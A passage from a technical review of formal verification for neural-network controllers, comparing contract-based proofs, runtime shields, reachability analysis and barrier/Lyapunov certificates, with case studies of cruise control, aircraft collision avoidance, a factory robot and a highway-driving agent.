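A counterexample shows that the network broke its contract, but this does not necessarily lead to an accident, because the contract may be stricter than necessary. Simulated trajectories did confirm a crash for the car and near-collisions for the aircraft. The airship result is weaker evidence of danger, but it illustrates that a network can pass its tests and still break its contract.

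Teuber and colleagues also compared NCubeV with four closed-loop tools, which compute how the network and the plant affect each other over a limited time. These tools had to check only 0.009 per cent of the cruise-control states. Three were inconclusive in every configuration tried. The fourth, NNV, took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds, a single decision period. NCubeV took 124 seconds for the retrained network.

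A closed-loop tool could in principle prove safety for unlimited time by showing that no trajectory leaves the invariant within one period. Teuber and colleagues tried this with NNV, but it can't represent the invariant's curved boundary. An approximation slightly larger than the invariant includes states from which a crash is unavoidable, so the proof fails. A slightly smaller one leaves out states near the edge, where the network is most likely to make a mistake. With the smaller region and one choice of settings, NNV "verified" part of the state space for the original network too, despite that network's known counterexamples.

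The comparison is somewhat unfair to the closed-loop tools, since they don't need a proved envelope and the run times leave out the work of producing one. But the two approaches do differ in what they can guarantee. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on closed-loop verification, still defines safety over a fixed number of time steps.

### Limits on size and architecture

The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 ReLUs, which is tiny compared with networks that process images or language, though some control tasks need no more. According to their review, earlier proofs over unlimited time in similar settings covered networks of at most 30 neurons. Some verifiers handle networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, but they only check small neighbourhoods around individual inputs. A contract has to hold in every state that satisfies the invariant, which is a much larger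 set.

Better engineering can move this limit but probably not remove it. Marzari and colleagues note that even the linear problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm avoids exponential running time in the worst case. The worst-case running time of the exact nonlinear check grows doubly exponentially with the number of inputs, and the cruise-control network had only two.

The theory covers more kinds of network than the tool does. VerSAILLE's theorem applies to feed-forward networks, where information flows only from input to output. It allows almost any common activation function, including the smooth sigmoid and tanh. Mosaic requires a piecewise linear activation function, and NCubeV accepts only ReLUs. The theorem as stated doesn't cover networks with memory, because their output depends on earlier inputs as well as the present state. In Marzari and colleagues' overview, most verifiers are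 for feed-forward or convolutional networks, and the one entry for transformers is marked as not ready for reinforcement-learning policies.

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) addresses a closely related bottleneck. A neural control barrier function is a learned function that defines a set of safe states, and proving that the system can stay in this set also involves nonlinear conditions. The paper replaces exact nonlinear solving with linear bounds, so it can verify significantly larger networks than solver-based tools can, including networks with smooth activation functions. Similar bounds might speed up contract queries, but using them alone would remove the exact check that the "do not climb" network needed to pass.

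### When the computer rounds

VerSAILLE's theorem assumes the network computes with exact real numbers. A real controller rounds at almost every operation, its sensors have limited accuracy, and its valves or brakes do not follow commands perfectly. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, extend the method to all three kinds of error. They describe control as a game between Demon, who chooses actions, and Angel, who controls the environment and chooses errors up to a given size. An envelope is robust if Demon can keep the system safe whatever errors Angel picks.

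The tank's contract fails this test when the inflow may be zero. At a level of exactly 1.0 m with no inflow, the only permitted limit is s = 0, and any leak in the valve will break the contract. Closing the valve earlier doesn't help, because a leak would still eventually bring the level down to the minimum. With an inflow of 0.02 m/s, the network with k = 0.1 leaves a reserve of 0.2 m after ten seconds, so the town could draw up to 0.02 m/s more than the limit the network sets.

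The published cruise-control envelope had the same flaw. At the edge of its safe region, the car had to brake with exactly the maximum force, so the slightest error could make it unsafe. The 2024 guarantee was correct for exact arithmetic but did not hold on a physical computer. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert revised the envelope, proved it safe and robust in KeYmaera X, and verified a network with 256 ReLUs again. The new proof tolerates errors of up to 1.0 in the acceleration, which ranged from −100 to 100 in the original study. It took 9.3 minutes, compared with 2 minutes when no errors were allowed. The two safe collision-avoidance networks also passed, in 27 and 19 minutes instead of 19 and 16.

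Rounding causes a different problem when a network chooses from a list of actions. If the scores for braking and keeping speed are almost equal, a tiny rounding error can change the decision. More precision can't prevent this entirely, so the proof has to show that both actions are permitted wherever an error could switch between them. This has been verified for a cruise-control network with three actions.

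They then used Daisy, a program that bounds rounding errors, to generate code for each network with rounding errors no larger than the proof allows. The networks needed at most 32 bits per number for the cars and 42 for the aircraft, and generating the code took 1.5 to 2 hours per network. This closes most of the gap between the verified network and the program that runs, but the proof still depends on NCubeV and its solvers making no unsound rounding errors.

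### Proof in advance or checks at run time?

A proof about the network and a shield use the same monitor formula, but they have different requirements.

| | Proof about the network | Monitor or shield |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the network | All weights | Only the proposed actions |
| Size | 270 ReLUs in the largest case above | Any |
| Work at run time | None | Evaluate the formula before an action takes effect |
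| Replacement action | Not needed if the proof covers every state | Needed |
| After retraining | Run the verifier again | No new proof |

Prebet and colleagues recommend the proof for systems without an obvious fallback and for continuous ranges of actions, where a shield can't test every alternative. The proof also shows engineers where a network goes wrong before anyone is at risk.

Shielding a network and proving the network itself safe differ most in effort when the network is retrained. The envelope, its safety proof and the monitor stay the same under both approaches, so a shield can guard the new network immediately. A proof about the old network no longer applies. In the tank, raising the gain from 0.1 to 0.12 makes a safe network unsafe, and nobody can tell by inspecting a network with thousands of weights whether an update has done something similar. Running NCubeV again took a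 minute or two for cruise control, but a complete analysis of an unsafe aircraft network took up to five and a half hours. If the controller runs on generated fixed-point code, that code must also be regenerated.

A proof that takes a few hours to compute is practical for a network that engineers retrain twice a year. The retrained network may fail the proof, in which case the engineer has to retrain it again, use a fallback in the unsafe regions, or keep the old version. An agent that keeps learning while it controls the plant would need a new proof after every update, so only run-time enforcement is practical for it.

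The two methods can be combined when only a small part of the state space remains unsafe. A fallback controller would have to take over only above 2 m for the tank with k = 0.12, and only at very small gaps for the retrained cruise control. This works because Mosaic lists all counterexample regions, not just the first one it finds. One of the aircraft networks has 49,428 such regions, so it would be simpler there to evaluate the monitor before every action.

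## What do methods that use no contract offer instead?

VerSAILLE can certify a network only if someone has already proved an envelope for the plant, which is not the case for many machines. Two families of closed-loop methods need no envelope. Reachability analysis computes which states the plant can reach under the network's control from a set of starting states. Certificate methods search for a function whose values show that no trajectory leaves a safe region.

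### How reachability analysis works

A reachability tool begins with a set that contains every permitted starting state. It computes all the actions the network might return for these states and encloses all the solutions of the differential equation up to the next decision. The resulting set, called an enclosure, contains every state the system can be in. It may also contain states the system never reaches, because the exact set usually has too complicated a shape to store. The tool repeats this for each decision up to a time limit. If no enclosure touches the unsafe set, the system is safe for that long.

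The extra states cause trouble because they are inputs to the next step. Take the tank with an inflow of 0.02 m/s, a decision every ten seconds, and the one-neuron network with k = 0.1, which sets the limit s = 0.1(h − 1) for levels above 1 m. Suppose the town always draws the full limit. The level at the next decision is then

h + 10·(0.02 − 0.1(h − 1)) = 1.2

whatever h was. A simple tool might store only the lowest and highest possible values of each quantity. If the tank starts between 1.4 and 1.6 m, the limit is between 0.04 and 0.06 m/s. To be safe, the tool combines the lowest level with the highest limit, which gives 1.4 + 0.2 − 0.6 = 1.0 m, and the highest level with the lowest limit, which gives 1.4 m.

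| Time | Possible levels | Enclosure | Width of enclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.4 to 1.6 m | 1.4 to 1.6 m | 0.2 m |
| 10 s | 1.2 m | 1.0 to 1.4 m | 0.4 m |
| 20 s | 1.2 m | 0.8 to 1.6 m | 0.8 m |
| 30 s | 1.2 m | 0.4 to 1.8 m | 1.4 m |

After 20 seconds the enclosure contains levels below the minimum of 1 m, so the proof fails even though the tank is safe. The network would never set a limit of 0.06 m/s at 1.4 m, but the calculation treats the level and the limit as unrelated.

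Better tools keep track of this relation. If a tool stores the limit as 0.1h − 0.1 instead of a range, the two terms in h cancel and the enclosure is exactly 1.2 m. Real networks bend in many places and most plants are nonlinear, so tools use linear or polynomial approximations with an error term. These errors still add up, but more slowly.

Another remedy is to split the starting set. If the simple tool treats 1.4 to 1.5 m and 1.5 to 1.6 m separately, it reaches the enclosure of 1.0 to 1.4 m after 20 seconds instead of ten, which is one decision later. But with six uncertain variables, halving the range of each produces 64 pieces.

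Reachability analysis can occasionally prove safety for unlimited time. In the exact calculation, every start between 1 and 2 m leads to 1.2 m, which is in the same range, so the same argument applies to all later decisions. The simple tool never gets this result because its enclosures keep growing. Most analyses therefore stop at a fixed time.

### What the tools can solve

The workshop on Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems (ARCH) runs a yearly competition with a category for neural-network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of the eighth round, in which four tools attempted 12 tasks on the same hardware. The table shows the results of three tools on 11 of these tasks, with only a selection for tasks that have several controllers. "Not proved" includes cases that a tool did not report.

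| Task | Plant variables | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | Proved, 3.2 s | Proved, 2.9 s | Proved, 0.5 s |
| Cart with a rotating weight, ReLU network | 4 | 20 s | Proved, 9 s | Proved, 2.9 s | Proved, 66 s |
| Car with unicycle dynamics | 4 | 10 s | Proved, 8 s | Proved, 11 s | Proved, 7 s |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | Proved, 4 s | Proved, 0.6 s | Proved, 4 s |
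| Double pendulum, "less robust" network | 4 | 1 s | Not proved | Proved, 67 s | Proved, 825 s |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 3 s | Proved, 5 s | Proved, 3 s | Proved, 7 s |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | Violation found | Violation found | Violation found |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 3,466 s | Not proved |
| Robot navigation, standard network | 4 | 6 s | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 135 s | Not proved |
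| Robot navigation, robust network | 4 | 6 s | Proved, 2.3 s | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 8 s |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 10 s | Smaller starting set only, 227 s | Not proved | Not proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | Not proved | Not proved | Not proved |

The twelfth task is aircraft collision avoidance over ten one-second steps, starting from four climb rates. CORA and CROWN-Reach proved two of the four cases safe when the pilot always chose the middle permitted acceleration. When the pilot chose the permitted acceleration that brought the aircraft closest together, only one case was safe. The tools found violations in the others.

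The number of plant variables is a poor guide to how hard a system is to verify. CORA handled the 12-variable quadrotor in 33 seconds, but no tool solved the full pole-balancing task, which has four variables. The pole-balancing controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so it makes 500 decisions in ten seconds, compared with 50 for the quadrotor. CORA succeeded on this task only after the starting range of each variable was shrunk to 40 per cent of its original width, which leaves about 2.6 per cent of the original volume of starting states.

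In the docking task, a spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that depends on its distance from the target. Simulations look safe, but CORA's enclosure "explodes over time", which Sasaki and colleagues blame on the nonlinear speed limit. The starting set probably makes this worse, because at its worst corner the spacecraft starts at a speed of 0.396 when the limit is 0.403, so even a slight overestimate crosses the limit. JuliaReach could prove safety when the starting velocities were halved.

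Training can make a network much easier to verify. The two navigation networks are the same size, but engineers trained the robust one on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified it about 180 times faster than the standard one.

The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the network updates its action continuously instead of holding it until the next decision. Under this assumption the single-pendulum controller violates its specification, although the other three tools proved the sampled version correct. A proof for one timing model doesn't carry over to the other. (For attitude control, the competition report lists immrax's result as a violation in its table but as a successful proof in its text.)

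The tools have mostly improved in speed since the previous year. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a round with the same four tools plus NNV. In 2026 the returning tools proved and refuted essentially the same cases, though JuliaReach cut its time for the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. All the networks have fewer than a thousand neurons.

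Marzari and colleagues still list the lack of standard benchmarks for multi-step verification as an open problem. The ARCH tasks come close to being such a benchmark, but Sasaki and colleagues mention reinforcement learning as the training method only for docking and navigation. Many of the networks for the other tasks learned to imitate an existing controller, which may make them smoother than a typical reinforcement-learning policy.

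The proofs also cover only a small range of starting states. In the cruise-control task, each car's initial speed varies by only 0.2, and the car ahead brakes in one prescribed way. A contract-based proof, by contrast, covers every state in the invariant.

### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

A certificate replaces the step-by-step computation with a condition on single states. Let x′ = f(x, π(x)) describe the plant under the policy π. A barrier function B assigns a number to each state, such that

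1. B(x) ≥ 0 for every starting state x;
2. B(x) < 0 for every unsafe state x;
3. ∇B(x)·f(x, π(x)) + α(B(x)) ≥ 0 for every state x with B(x) ≥ 0.

∇B is the gradient of B, so ∇B·f is the rate at which B changes along a trajectory. The function α is increasing with α(0) = 0, for example α(B) = 0.1·B. The third condition lets B fall quickly well inside the safe region, but only more and more slowly as B approaches zero, and not at all at zero. A trajectory that starts with B ≥ 0 therefore never reaches an unsafe state. The states with B ≥ 0 form an invariant, like the ones engineers supply in a dL proof.

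A Lyapunov function V shows that the system also settles down at a resting state x\*. It must satisfy V(x\*) = 0, and for every other state in some region around x\*

V(x) > 0 and ∇V(x)·f(x, π(x)) < 0

V then decreases along every trajectory, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. Suppose the tank's network with k = 0.1 could adjust the limit continuously and the town always drew the full limit. Above 1 m, the level h would follow h′ = −0.1(h − 1.2). With V = (h − 1.2)², V changes at the rate −0.2V, so the level approaches 1.2 m. A system's region of attraction is the set of states from which it settles in this way.

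These conditions assume that the controller reacts at every instant, so they can certify an agent that is unsafe when it acts only at sample times. Suppose B = h − 1 and the network has k = 0.12. Since the town draws at most s, B changes at a rate of at least i − 0.12(h − 1). With α(B) = 0.12·B, the third condition becomes i ≥ 0, which is true at every level. The certificate is correct for a valve that moves continuously, but with ten seconds between decisions, this network is unsafe above 2 m. For a sampled agent, the condition has to compare B at successive decisions, or the state has to include the clock and the action in force, as the invariant J for the tank does.

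A control barrier function is a version that leaves out the policy. As *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* defines it, the function has to meet the third condition only for the best available action in each state. This proves that a safe action always exists but not that the agent takes it, so, like an envelope, the function needs a filter at run time or a separate proof about the network.

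### A learner proposes and a verifier refutes

Finding B or V is the hard part. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) explains that engineers traditionally build Lyapunov functions by hand from physical ideas such as energy. Sum-of-squares programming, an optimisation method, can find them automatically, but generally only when the plant and the certificate are polynomials. Many researchers now train a neural network to be the certificate, because a network can represent functions of almost any shape.

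Training and verification alternate. The learner picks sample states and adjusts the certificate until the conditions hold at all of them. The verifier then searches the whole region for a state where a condition fails. If it finds one, the learner adds this counterexample to its samples and trains again. If the verifier shows that no such state exists, the certificate is valid. The loop may never end, which leaves open whether the agent is safe.

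Fitting every sample does not prove that a candidate is safe until it has been verified. Suppose the left side of the third condition, for some candidate in the tank, equals (h − 1.25)² − 0.001, and the samples lie at 1.0 m, 1.1 m, 1.2 m and so on. The smallest value at any sample is 0.0015, so every sample passes, but the condition fails between about 1.22 and 1.28 m. The safety argument needs the condition to hold at every state with B ≥ 0, because a trajectory might leave the safe region through a single gap. Training also removes violations at the samples, so the remaining ones tend to lie away from them.

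A verified certificate can still be useless. If B equals −1 everywhere, the second and third conditions are both true, the third because no state has B ≥ 0. Only the first condition rules this candidate out. A contract whose assumption never holds is vacuous in the same way. A less extreme certificate may be valid only for a tiny region around the resting state.

The verifier is the bottleneck because it has to handle the gradient of the certificate network, which appears in the third condition, as well as the network's output. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* identifies the size of this network and the number of plant variables as the two limiting factors. Its method computes linear bounds on the gradient, layer by layer, and divides the state space more finely wherever the bounds are too loose to decide whether the condition holds.

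### Certificate results from 2025 and 2026

In 2024, Teuber and colleagues wrote that learned barrier certificates in continuous time were still limited to simple linear controllers. Since then, *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) has trained and verified neural controllers together with Lyapunov functions for several nonlinear continuous-time systems. The regions of attraction had 5 to 150,000 times the volume of those from earlier methods. Verification was up to 10,000 times faster than with dReal, a solver for nonlinear arithmetic.

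*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses certificate networks whose output can change only at a limited rate, so a check at one state also gives information about nearby states. For a system with three variables, verification succeeded in all four training runs, whereas the solver dReal ran for more than an hour without an answer in three out of four trials. The method also worked with a model of an industrial robot arm, where local bounds on the network's derivatives sped up verification.

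*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) merges the learner and the verifier by training on whole sets of states, so a certificate is valid by construction once training converges. A network with a single linear layer was consistently enough for a linear system with four variables, but it failed on a system with an exponential term, even after 10,000 passes of training. The complexity the certificate needed therefore depended more on the equations than on the number of variables. For systems with random disturbances, *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) reports certificates in three to five dimensions.

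These systems are small, and the researchers chose their own examples, so the results are harder to compare than those from the competition. Marzari and colleagues conclude that certificates "shift rather than eliminate" the verification burden. This seems fair, since somebody still has to verify a neural network. The advantage is that the result has no time limit and nobody has to find the invariant by hand.

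### Comparison with contract-based proof

| | Reachability analysis | Certificate | Contract-based proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a person has to supply | Plant model, starting states, safe or goal states | The same, and a general form for the certificate | The same, and a contract with an invariant |
| Time covered | 0.4 to 40 s in the ARCH tasks | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Plant variables | 2 to 12 in the ARCH tasks | Mostly 3 to 5 in the results above | Limited by the arithmetic, not by a grid of states |
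| Code that has to be correct | The whole tool | The final verifier, but not the learner | The core of KeYmaera X, an arithmetic solver, and a monitor or network verifier |
| After retraining | Run the analysis again | Check the old certificate, and search for a new one if it fails | Keep the system proof, and check the network again or keep the shield |

Contract-based proof has a smaller advantage in trusted code than it first appears to, because the small core of KeYmaera X checks only the envelope. A proof about the network also relies on NCubeV and its solvers, which a shield doesn't need and which are no simpler than the verifier for a certificate. Certificates could end up needing less trusted code, because anyone can check a finished certificate with a different program. *LLM2Cert* (2026) has a language model propose certificates and verifies them with an SMT solver or in Lean, a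 theorem prover, so the language model's mistakes can't lead to a false proof.

Whether a result can be reused after retraining also depends on the method. A reachability tool has to repeat the whole analysis, but for cruise control this takes a few seconds and runs automatically. A barrier function for a particular policy may fail after that policy is updated. A control barrier function doesn't depend on the policy, so it stays valid after retraining, as an envelope does.

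Reachability analysis is the best choice for a short manoeuvre with a known start, especially if nobody knows an invariant. It can also prove that the system reaches its goal, which a safety contract doesn't cover. Several ARCH tasks, such as steering a car into a target region within ten seconds, require this proof.

A certificate suits a machine that has few variables, has to stay near a resting state for as long as it runs, and has dynamics too awkward for a person to find the invariant. Balancing a pole is a typical case. Reachability analysis could first show that the pole gets close to upright, and a Lyapunov function could then show that it stays there. Each proof would be easier than the one in the ARCH task, where one enclosure has to remain tight through 500 decisions.

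Contract-based proof is worth the manual work when the physics is well understood and the agent changes often. The tank's contract took only a few lines of algebra. For a 12-variable quadrotor, an engineer might spend months looking for an invariant that permits useful flight, while CORA can check five seconds of flight under a particular network in about half a minute.

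## Which control systems have been verified, and what did the proofs find?

Vehicles and mobile robots suit contract-based proof because engineers know their equations of motion well. By 2020, researchers had applied it to aircraft collision avoidance protocols, the European Train Control System and quadcopters, according to *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020). *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) describes how Mitsch and colleagues proved that a ground robot keeps a sufficient distance from fixed and moving obstacles. They used KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, and it carried out 85 per cent of the proof steps automatically. A later version of the proof allowed for imperfect sensors and also showed that the robot makes progress.

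That robot followed a published navigation method, the dynamic window algorithm, so Mitsch and colleagues could write the algorithm itself into the hybrid program. For a learning agent, the hybrid program can contain only a contract in place of the algorithm.

### A factory robot among moving machines

*Formal Verification of Intelligent Cyber-Physical Systems* (Herber, Adelt and Liebrenz, 2021) gives an early account of verifying a reinforcement-learning agent that steers a ground robot through a factory where other machines, called opponents, also move. The contract states the minimum safety distances the agent must keep. By replacing the agent block with this contract, Herber and colleagues could verify in KeYmaera X that the whole system avoids collisions.

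A simple contract of this kind can be worked out by hand. Let r be the distance to the nearest opponent, v the robot's speed, w the opponents' top speed and r_min the minimum distance. In the worst case, the robot and the opponent drive straight at each other until the robot's next decision, so the distance shrinks by T(v + w). The contract is then

v = 0 ∨ r − T·(v + w) ≥ r_min

With T = 0.5 s, w = 1 m/s and r_min = 0.5 m, the robot may drive at up to 2 m/s when the opponent is 2 metres away, and at up to 0.4 m/s when it is 1.2 metres away. At 1 metre or less, it has to stand still. (This assumes that the robot can stop instantly. A heavier robot would need its braking distance added, like the car in Platzer's example.)

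The contract always permits the agent to choose v = 0, but an opponent can still drive into a stationary robot, so the opponents need a contract too. Suppose they are robots with the same contract and top speed. If at least one of two robots is moving, the moving robot's contract keeps the distance between them above r_min until its next decision, whatever the other robot does. If neither is moving, the distance does not change. Two robots that start far enough apart therefore never collide.

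The contract can also stop the robots from ever reaching their destinations. If two robots meet head-on, each moving at 1 m/s from 2 metres apart, they are 1 metre apart after half a second. Neither may then move again, even backwards, because the contract limits a robot's speed in every direction. A better contract would limit only the robot's speed towards its opponent. A robot that backs away at 1 m/s from an opponent with the same top speed keeps its distance, so the contract need not forbid this. However, the proof would be harder because the worst-case reaction would depend on angles as well as speeds. Herber and colleagues describe it as an open challenge to find contracts that are abstract enough for a proof to scale but precise enough not to restrict the agent too much.

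Adelt and colleagues say the robot shows that their approach is practical, scalable and flexible. The proof supports the claim that it is practical, at least for Simulink models. One robot is weak evidence that it is scalable, especially since the group could not prove every property of its larger models without first replacing components with contracts.

### A car on the highway

ABZ, a conference on formal methods, sets a case study for researchers to work on. For 2025, Leuschel, Vu and Rutenkolk specified a car driving on a highway, controlled by a neural network trained with reinforcement learning. The case study uses highway-env, an existing traffic simulator. This makes it useful for judging contracts, because neither the specification nor the simulator was designed around any one proof method.

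The model by Prebet and colleagues has one lane and two cars, the agent's and one other. With the names of its parts changed for readability, it is

```
system = (other; (agent ∪ ?(t < t_a + T)); limits; motion)*
```

where t is the present time and t_a the time of the agent's last decision. In each round, the other car first picks any acceleration within its physical limits. The agent then either makes a decision or, if fewer than T seconds have passed since its last one, does nothing. Its reaction time may therefore vary from one decision to the next, as long as it never exceeds T. The program `limits` sets a car's acceleration to zero when the car has stopped or reached the speed limit, so that a braking car doesn't start to drive backwards. Finally, both cars move.

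The brakes may vary as well. The agent can count on a deceleration of at least b, while the other car may brake as hard as B, which is at least as large. If the agent's car is behind, full braking avoids a crash when

x + v²/(2b) + L < y + u²/(2B)

Here x and v are the position and speed of the agent's car, y and u are those of the car ahead, and L is the length of a car. The inequality requires the agent's car to stop at least one car length short of where the car ahead stops. The theorem does not cover starting states that violate it.

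For any other acceleration a, the agent has to be able to wait until its next decision and still stop in time. If the car is still moving by then, the left side grows by

(1 + a/b)·(v·T + a·T²/2)

The second factor is the distance the car travels in T seconds. Multiplying this distance by a/b gives the change in stopping distance due to the new speed. If the car stops before the next decision, the contract uses the car's actual deceleration instead.

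The table shows how much room each action needs in an example where both cars are 5 metres long and drive at 20 m/s, T is one second, and the car ahead can brake at 5 m/s². Distances are between corresponding points on the two cars, so the cars touch at 5 metres.

| Agent's action | Distance needed if its brakes guarantee 5 m/s² | Distance needed if its brakes guarantee 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 5 m | 31.7 m |
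| Keep speed | 25 m | 51.7 m |
| Accelerate at 5 m/s² | 50 m | 91.7 m |

If the guaranteed braking is weaker, the first two distances grow by almost 27 metres and the third by more. The agent has to keep the extra distance even when its brakes work perfectly, because the contract covers the worst brakes the model allows.

If the agent's car is ahead, the other car could hit it from behind. Prebet and colleagues describe this case as seen by an observer travelling at the speed limit. To this observer, a car accelerating to the limit looks like one braking to a stop, so nearly the same formulas apply. Suppose the limit is 30 m/s, the agent's car drives at 20 m/s and can accelerate at 5 m/s², and the other car approaches at 30 m/s. The agent's car loses 10 metres to the other while it speeds up, so the cars must start more than 15 metres apart.

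The agent needs to brake when the other car is close ahead and accelerate when it is close behind. On a real lane, there may be close cars both ahead and behind, and then no action satisfies both conditions. This conflict can't arise in the theorem because its model has only one other car. A contract for three cars would have to assume something about the driver behind, for instance that he doesn't accelerate into the car in front of him.

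KeYmaera X proved that the cars never collide in either case, for trips of any length. The invariant has the same form as J for the tank, with the time remaining until the next compulsory decision in place of T. The main proof for a car driving behind another has about 21,000 steps and runs in 15 seconds, after a lemma about the motion that takes 21 seconds.

The network scores three actions (brake, keep speed, accelerate) instead of returning an acceleration, and the car takes the action with the highest score. Prebet and colleagues therefore wrote a second controller model with three scores and proved that it refines the first, so the safety proof also applies to it. They also simplified the monitor. It always allows braking, because it is only used in states that satisfy the invariant, and it allows the other two actions if the distance is large enough. KeYmaera X took 105 seconds to prove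 the two monitors equivalent, longer than it took for any of the safety proofs.

### What the verifier found in two networks

The first network had two layers of 256 ReLUs. Prebet and colleagues trained it with the scripts from the case study, after correcting a setting described below. They tested it in 1,000 runs with ordinary simulated traffic and 1,000 where the car ahead made an emergency stop and the agent could brake only at its minimum guaranteed force. All runs started in states that satisfied the invariant, so a crash was always avoidable. They compared the network alone with two forms of enforcement: a monitor that switches to a fallback controller, and a shield that picks the network's highest-rated permitted action.

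| Traffic | Measure | Network alone | Monitor with fallback | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Reward | 17.63 | 16.72 | 17.63 |
| Ordinary | Runs with a crash | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Car ahead brakes hard | Reward | 5.44 | 16.47 | 16.47 |
| Car ahead brakes hard | Runs with a crash | 99.6% | 0% | 0% |

In ordinary traffic, the network appeared perfect, and adding the fallback controller only reduced the reward, by about 5 per cent. In the second test, the same network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs without enforcement, while the shield and the fallback each prevented every crash and tripled the reward. The shield performed at least as well as the fallback in both tests. Its advantage in ordinary traffic is consistent with the argument that a network's second choice may still be a good one. The shielded car kept its speed in 6.3 per cent of time steps, whereas the car with the fallback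 never did.

NCubeV analysed the first network more completely, returning 14,917 regions of inputs with forbidden actions in 3.6 hours. In ordinary traffic, where the random test had found no crashes, simulations started from these regions produced 538, all of which braking would have prevented. With an emergency stop ahead, simulations from these regions produced 3,593 crashes.

The cause was the agent's training in highway-env, where the surrounding cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model and rarely brake hard. The agent therefore had little opportunity to learn how to respond to hard braking. It also learned that its own brakes always work at full strength, which the specification doesn't guarantee.

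Prebet and colleagues tried to correct this with the second network, described in the introduction. At every decision, each surrounding car had a 15 per cent chance of starting an emergency stop, and 80 per cent of training runs started in states where a crash was avoidable. They gave the network only two layers of 16 neurons to make it easier to verify. They assumed that the agent's brakes always work at full strength, which made the task simpler than the first network's.

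The second network did much better in the usual random test, with no crashes in 1,000 runs, whereas the first had crashed in 99.6 per cent of runs with a braking car. Yet in ordinary traffic, the regions that NCubeV found for the second network led to more crashes, 4,852 from 11,059 regions compared with 538 from 14,917 for the first. This doesn't prove that the second network is worse, because the second search covered up to five cars instead of two, and regions vary so much in size that their number is a poor guide to how often the car will enter one. But better training clearly fixed only the failures that the random test could detect and left thousands of others.

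The search with up to five cars also relied on the assumption that each car drives faster than the one behind it. This excludes pile-ups, in which the car ahead hits something and stops much more abruptly than its brakes would allow, so a network that passed this search could still crash in a pile-up.

### When the specification and the simulator disagree

The first obstacle in the highway study was that the agent's actions don't always do what their names suggest. The simulator's "brake" only lowers a target speed, so a slow car can speed up if the new target is still above its current speed. "Faster" can make a fast car brake, although in the specification it always means accelerating up to the speed limit. If the car drives at 30 m/s and its target is 20 m/s, "faster" raises the target to 25 m/s, and the car slows down.

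This matters most when a shield is in place. If the car ahead is close, the shield permits only "brake", but the simulator may respond to that action by accelerating, so enforcing the contract can cause the crash it was meant to prevent. Prebet and colleagues therefore switched the simulator to direct acceleration commands and trained new networks. Their counterexamples are evidence about those networks, not the original ones.

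Even the corrected setting is easy to get wrong. It should be two numbers, the lowest and highest acceleration. If a user supplies a list of three actions, such as −5, 0 and 5 m/s², the simulator uses the first two as the range and spaces the actions between them. The agent's actions would then be −5, −2.5 and 0 m/s², so it could never accelerate. Python accepts both forms, so the program gives no type error.

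Another mismatch is that the model describes continuous motion, while the highway-env simulator advances the cars in short steps using Euler's method. In its simplest form, this method moves a car at its old speed for a whole step and then updates the speed. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² from 20 m/s should stop after 40 metres, but the method gives 41 metres with ten steps per second and 40.1 with a hundred. At ten steps per second, a car that should stop half a metre short of an obstacle therefore hits it in the simulation.

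Prebet and colleagues noticed the problem because some crashes seemed to contradict their proof. In simulations from the second network's counterexamples, 181 crashes in ordinary traffic and 40 with a braking car ahead also happened when the car braked as hard as it could. The crashes under full braking disappeared when the simulator used finer steps, but in almost all cases the car still crashed under the network's control. Simulator errors therefore account for only a small part of the result.

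The mismatches also weakened the shield. Justified Speculative Control normally checks actions only while the observed motion matches the model, which would have switched the shield off in most highway-env states. Prebet and colleagues relaxed the rule to check only whether the state satisfies the invariant. They also had to widen the permitted speeds because the simulator sometimes produced values outside the legal range. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover the runs in the table, though their zero crashes are strong experimental evidence.

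It isn't obvious which side should be changed in such a conflict. Prebet and colleagues treated the specification as correct and changed the simulator. They acknowledge that they could instead have built a different dL model, and that many projects have no written specification to show which is right. Neither choice is enough for an agent that will drive a real car, because the specification and the simulator could match and both be wrong about the brakes.

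### Other formal models of highway driving

Vu, Dunkelau and Leuschel had already modelled highway-env in 2024 to validate agents and safety shields. They used ProB, a tool for animating and checking models with discrete steps. Prebet and colleagues point out that their model, unlike the ProB one, explicitly represents the cars' continuous motion and supports proofs about the network. A discrete-step model can show that a rule such as "brake when the car ahead is too close" is applied consistently, but by itself it can't rule out a crash between two steps, as in the example of the car and the wall.

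Event-B is a language in which engineers refine an abstract model into a detailed one and prove each refinement correct. Banach and Butler used a hybrid version, which can express continuous change, for cruise control in 2013, though without a neural network. A third approach, by Shperberg and colleagues (2022), builds a shield from experience by adding a rule after each catastrophic action. This requires no model of the cars' motion, but the agent has to take a catastrophic action before the shield can forbid it. That is acceptable in a simulator, but the shield would still lack rules for rare events, such as the emergency stops that highway-env hardly ever produces.

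### Real robots and industrial machines

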